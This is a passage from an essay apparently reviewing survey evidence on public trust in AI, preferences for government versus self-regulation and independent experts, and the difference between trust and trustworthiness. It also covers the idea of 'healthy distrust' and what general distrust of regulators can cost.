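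Their preference for government over self-regulation was only about a quarter as large, so people chose the government proposals about 51.5% of the time. The preference was clear in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. For AI at work, people had no clear preference. The experiment therefore does not show overwhelming public demand for state inspectors. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not include independent experts as an option, and these were the most popular choice in the Gallup survey.

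The wording of the alternatives may also determine which one most people choose. In a survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI describes, 58% of people said advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important than protecting affected industries through regulation, while 41% said the opposite. People can prefer safety to innovation and also prefer medical progress to protecting industries without contradicting themselves, but a government could cite either survey to support the policy it already had in mind.

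### Which checks reassure people

Gillespie and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Large majorities agreed with every suggestion.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if..." | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organization trains its employees in safe use | 84% |
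| Humans can correct or override it | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It adheres to international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

Independent assurance came last, well behind training courses for employees. KPMG, an audit firm that might have benefited from a different result, helped fund the study. The ranking suggests that public opinion may not lead companies to the most effective checks. An organization could try to look trustworthy by running a training course and appointing a human reviewer, without ever being audited. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that they would still miss many of the AI's mistakes.

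The answers are less informative than they look, because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements. Respondents did not have to choose between an auditor and a training course, as they would have in a conjoint experiment. The Americans who wanted independent experts were answering a different question, about who should test AI. People can have a view on that without expecting the tests to make them trust AI.

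### Does oversight produce trust?

Sztompka predicted that built-in distrust would help produce trust, and at first sight the Melbourne study strongly supports him. People who thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a statistical model of what predicts trust, belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions had a weight of 0.62, while knowledge of AI had a weight of 0.11. This fits Knowles and Richards's view that the public responds more to institutions than to explanations.

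But part of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. Gillespie and colleagues measured the adequacy of regulation with four statements, one of which was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. Feeling comfortable with AI is close to trusting it. The institutional part of the model also includes confidence in companies and governments to use AI in the public's interest, which is close to trust too.

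Causation could also run the other way, since people who already trust AI may assume that somebody regulates it. Or a third factor, such as income, could explain both. High earners in the study were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and 69% of them thought regulation adequate, compared with 28% of low earners. This may be because high earners have had better experiences with AI.

People's beliefs about regulation also have little to do with the regulation itself. In the Melbourne study, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered the rules adequate, so at least a quarter must have approved of rules they had never heard of. In India, which has no general law on AI, 73% thought the safeguards adequate, compared with 23% in Finland, where the EU's AI Act applies. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so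 this comparison can't show that the Act fails to reassure people.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) examined whether trust in institutions carries over to AI. It used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was a general belief that science and technology make the world better. This belief was among the leading predictors in every country.

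Trust in institutions was a much less reliable predictor. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. In three of the groups, people who thought their country's institutions competent and honest were clearly more favourable to AI. The other groups showed no clear relationship. In a model that covered the whole sample and controlled for other attitudes, relatively high confidence in government was even associated with a less favourable view. The differences between groups are tentative, because most disappeared when Flanders and Nungsari drew the groups differently.

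They suggest two ways in which institutions could affect opinions of AI. Under "stewardship", people welcome AI because they trust their institutions to govern it. Under "substitution", they welcome it because they distrust the people it might replace. Someone who thinks local judges take bribes, for example, might prefer a machine. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but the second would make trust in AI a less reliable measure of successful AI governance, because trust could rise as courts and ministries got worse.

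Two survey experiments come closer to isolating the effect of oversight. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* reports the results, from 1,195 people asked about financial technology companies. People trusted a company less when softer forms of regulation, such as self-regulation, replaced direct control by the state. They also trusted it more if they trusted the regulator.

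This is better evidence for Sztompka than any of the correlations, though it covers only part of his theory. People reacted to a description of a company, not to years of living under a regulator that sometimes published serious faults. Sztompka was also writing about trust throughout a society, which a short questionnaire cannot create.

In *Designing for trust*, a paper for a 2025 political science panel on AI and distrust, Leidorf-Tidå and König argue, much as Knowles and Richards did, that most citizens can't judge AI systems themselves. They conclude that people's view of the regulator may matter more than their view of the systems. They designed a conjoint experiment to find out which type of regulatory regime citizens expect to work best. Such expectations can be wrong. For example, most people would probably have thought Gujarat's old rules sounded strict, because the auditors were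 certified and factories had to replace them every three years.

### Why more trust can be a mistake

Whether a rise in trust is good depends on which of Maggetti's four combinations of trust and trustworthiness it leads to:

| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They benefit from a good tool | They rely on a bad tool, and its errors go unchecked |
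| **People do not trust it** | They miss out on a good tool | They avoid a bad tool, or check its work |

A survey can measure whether people trust AI tools but not whether the tools deserve it. Suppose 60 out of 100 AI tools deserve trust, and people trust 30 of these good tools and 10 of the bad ones. They trust 40 tools in total and judge 60 correctly, counting the 30 bad tools they distrust. If an inspectorate publishes its findings and people come to trust 20 more of the good tools, they will trust 60 tools and judge 80 correctly. If an advertising campaign instead persuades them to trust 20 more of the bad tools, they will also trust 60 but judge only 40 correctly. A pollster would report the same rise in trust, from 40% to 60%, in both cases.

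Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the past year in nearly every country it tracked. The chatbots may have become more reliable, or people may have grown used to them. To find out, someone would have to test the chatbots rather than interview more people. Distrust in rich English-speaking countries is equally hard to interpret. Americans may be too suspicious, or they may have noticed something that people elsewhere have missed.

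A match between trust and trustworthiness would be a better target for policy than the "manufactured trust" that Maggetti and Busuioc warn about. A researcher could measure this match by giving people several systems with known error rates and seeing whether they relied more on the accurate ones.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues want users to develop "healthy distrust", a careful and justified attitude towards particular uses of AI. They reject the common assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, because a person can have both towards the same system. A doctor might trust software to find tumours in scans like those it was trained on, but distrust it for a child if it was trained only on scans of adults. If she had to rate her trust from 1 to 7 in a survey, she might give the same answer, 4, as someone who had never thought about it.

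This changes what a good explanation of an AI system should achieve. Paaßen and colleagues point out that an accurate explanation may give people reasons to distrust a system in some respects, and that this distrust can be the right reaction. If the doctor reads in the manual that nobody tested the software on children, she will rely on it less for them, and her patients will be safer.

Healthy distrust takes knowledge that many users lack, as Leidorf-Tidå and König's argument implies. A patient can't inspect the training data, but she can ask who profits from a mistake, as the woman with the health insurer did in Paaßen and colleagues' example, and whether anyone independent has tested the system. Routine inspections would give her more to go on than general suspicion. In the example of the 100 tools, a person who distrusted all of them would avoid the 40 bad ones and lose the benefit of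 the other 60.

### What general distrust can cost

*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 300 papers, treats distrust as a barrier to useful technology. In one of its examples, medical imaging could benefit greatly from AI, but doctors, patients and others have been slow to accept the tools, partly because they do not trust them. The review also mentions legal, regulatory and ethical obstacles, so it is unclear how much distrust itself slowed adoption. It is also sensible for a hospital to wait for evidence, as long as someone is collecting it.

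Distrust doesn't always stop people from using AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and that 63% had used it. Since these figures add up to 121%, at least 21% of Americans had used AI without trusting it much. Trying a chatbot carries little risk, though. The same people might refuse an AI diagnosis, which could harm them far more than not using a chatbot.

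General distrust might also turn people against the regulators that checking depends on, but the evidence is mixed. Using a representative American survey from 2023, *Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between support for regulation and trust in either government or AI companies across the seven countries they studied. However, they suspect that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to self-regulation because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology.

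If distrust of government reduces support for regulation, AI companies benefit from that distrust, even when the public distrusts them too. But the American results suggest that many people have very little confidence in Congress and still want safety rules. Their preference for independent experts over government testers may be an attempt to have checks without trusting politicians, although someone in government would still have to give those experts access to the companies' models.

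The harm caused by distrust of a regulator depends on her powers. If she can only publish warnings, she protects only the people who believe them, but if she can keep a dangerous model off the market, she also protects people who distrust her judgment. Even with that power, she can't make a suspicious patient accept a tool that has passed every test. She also needs enough public support to keep her powers, because voters who see no use for her can elect legislators who will abolish her office.
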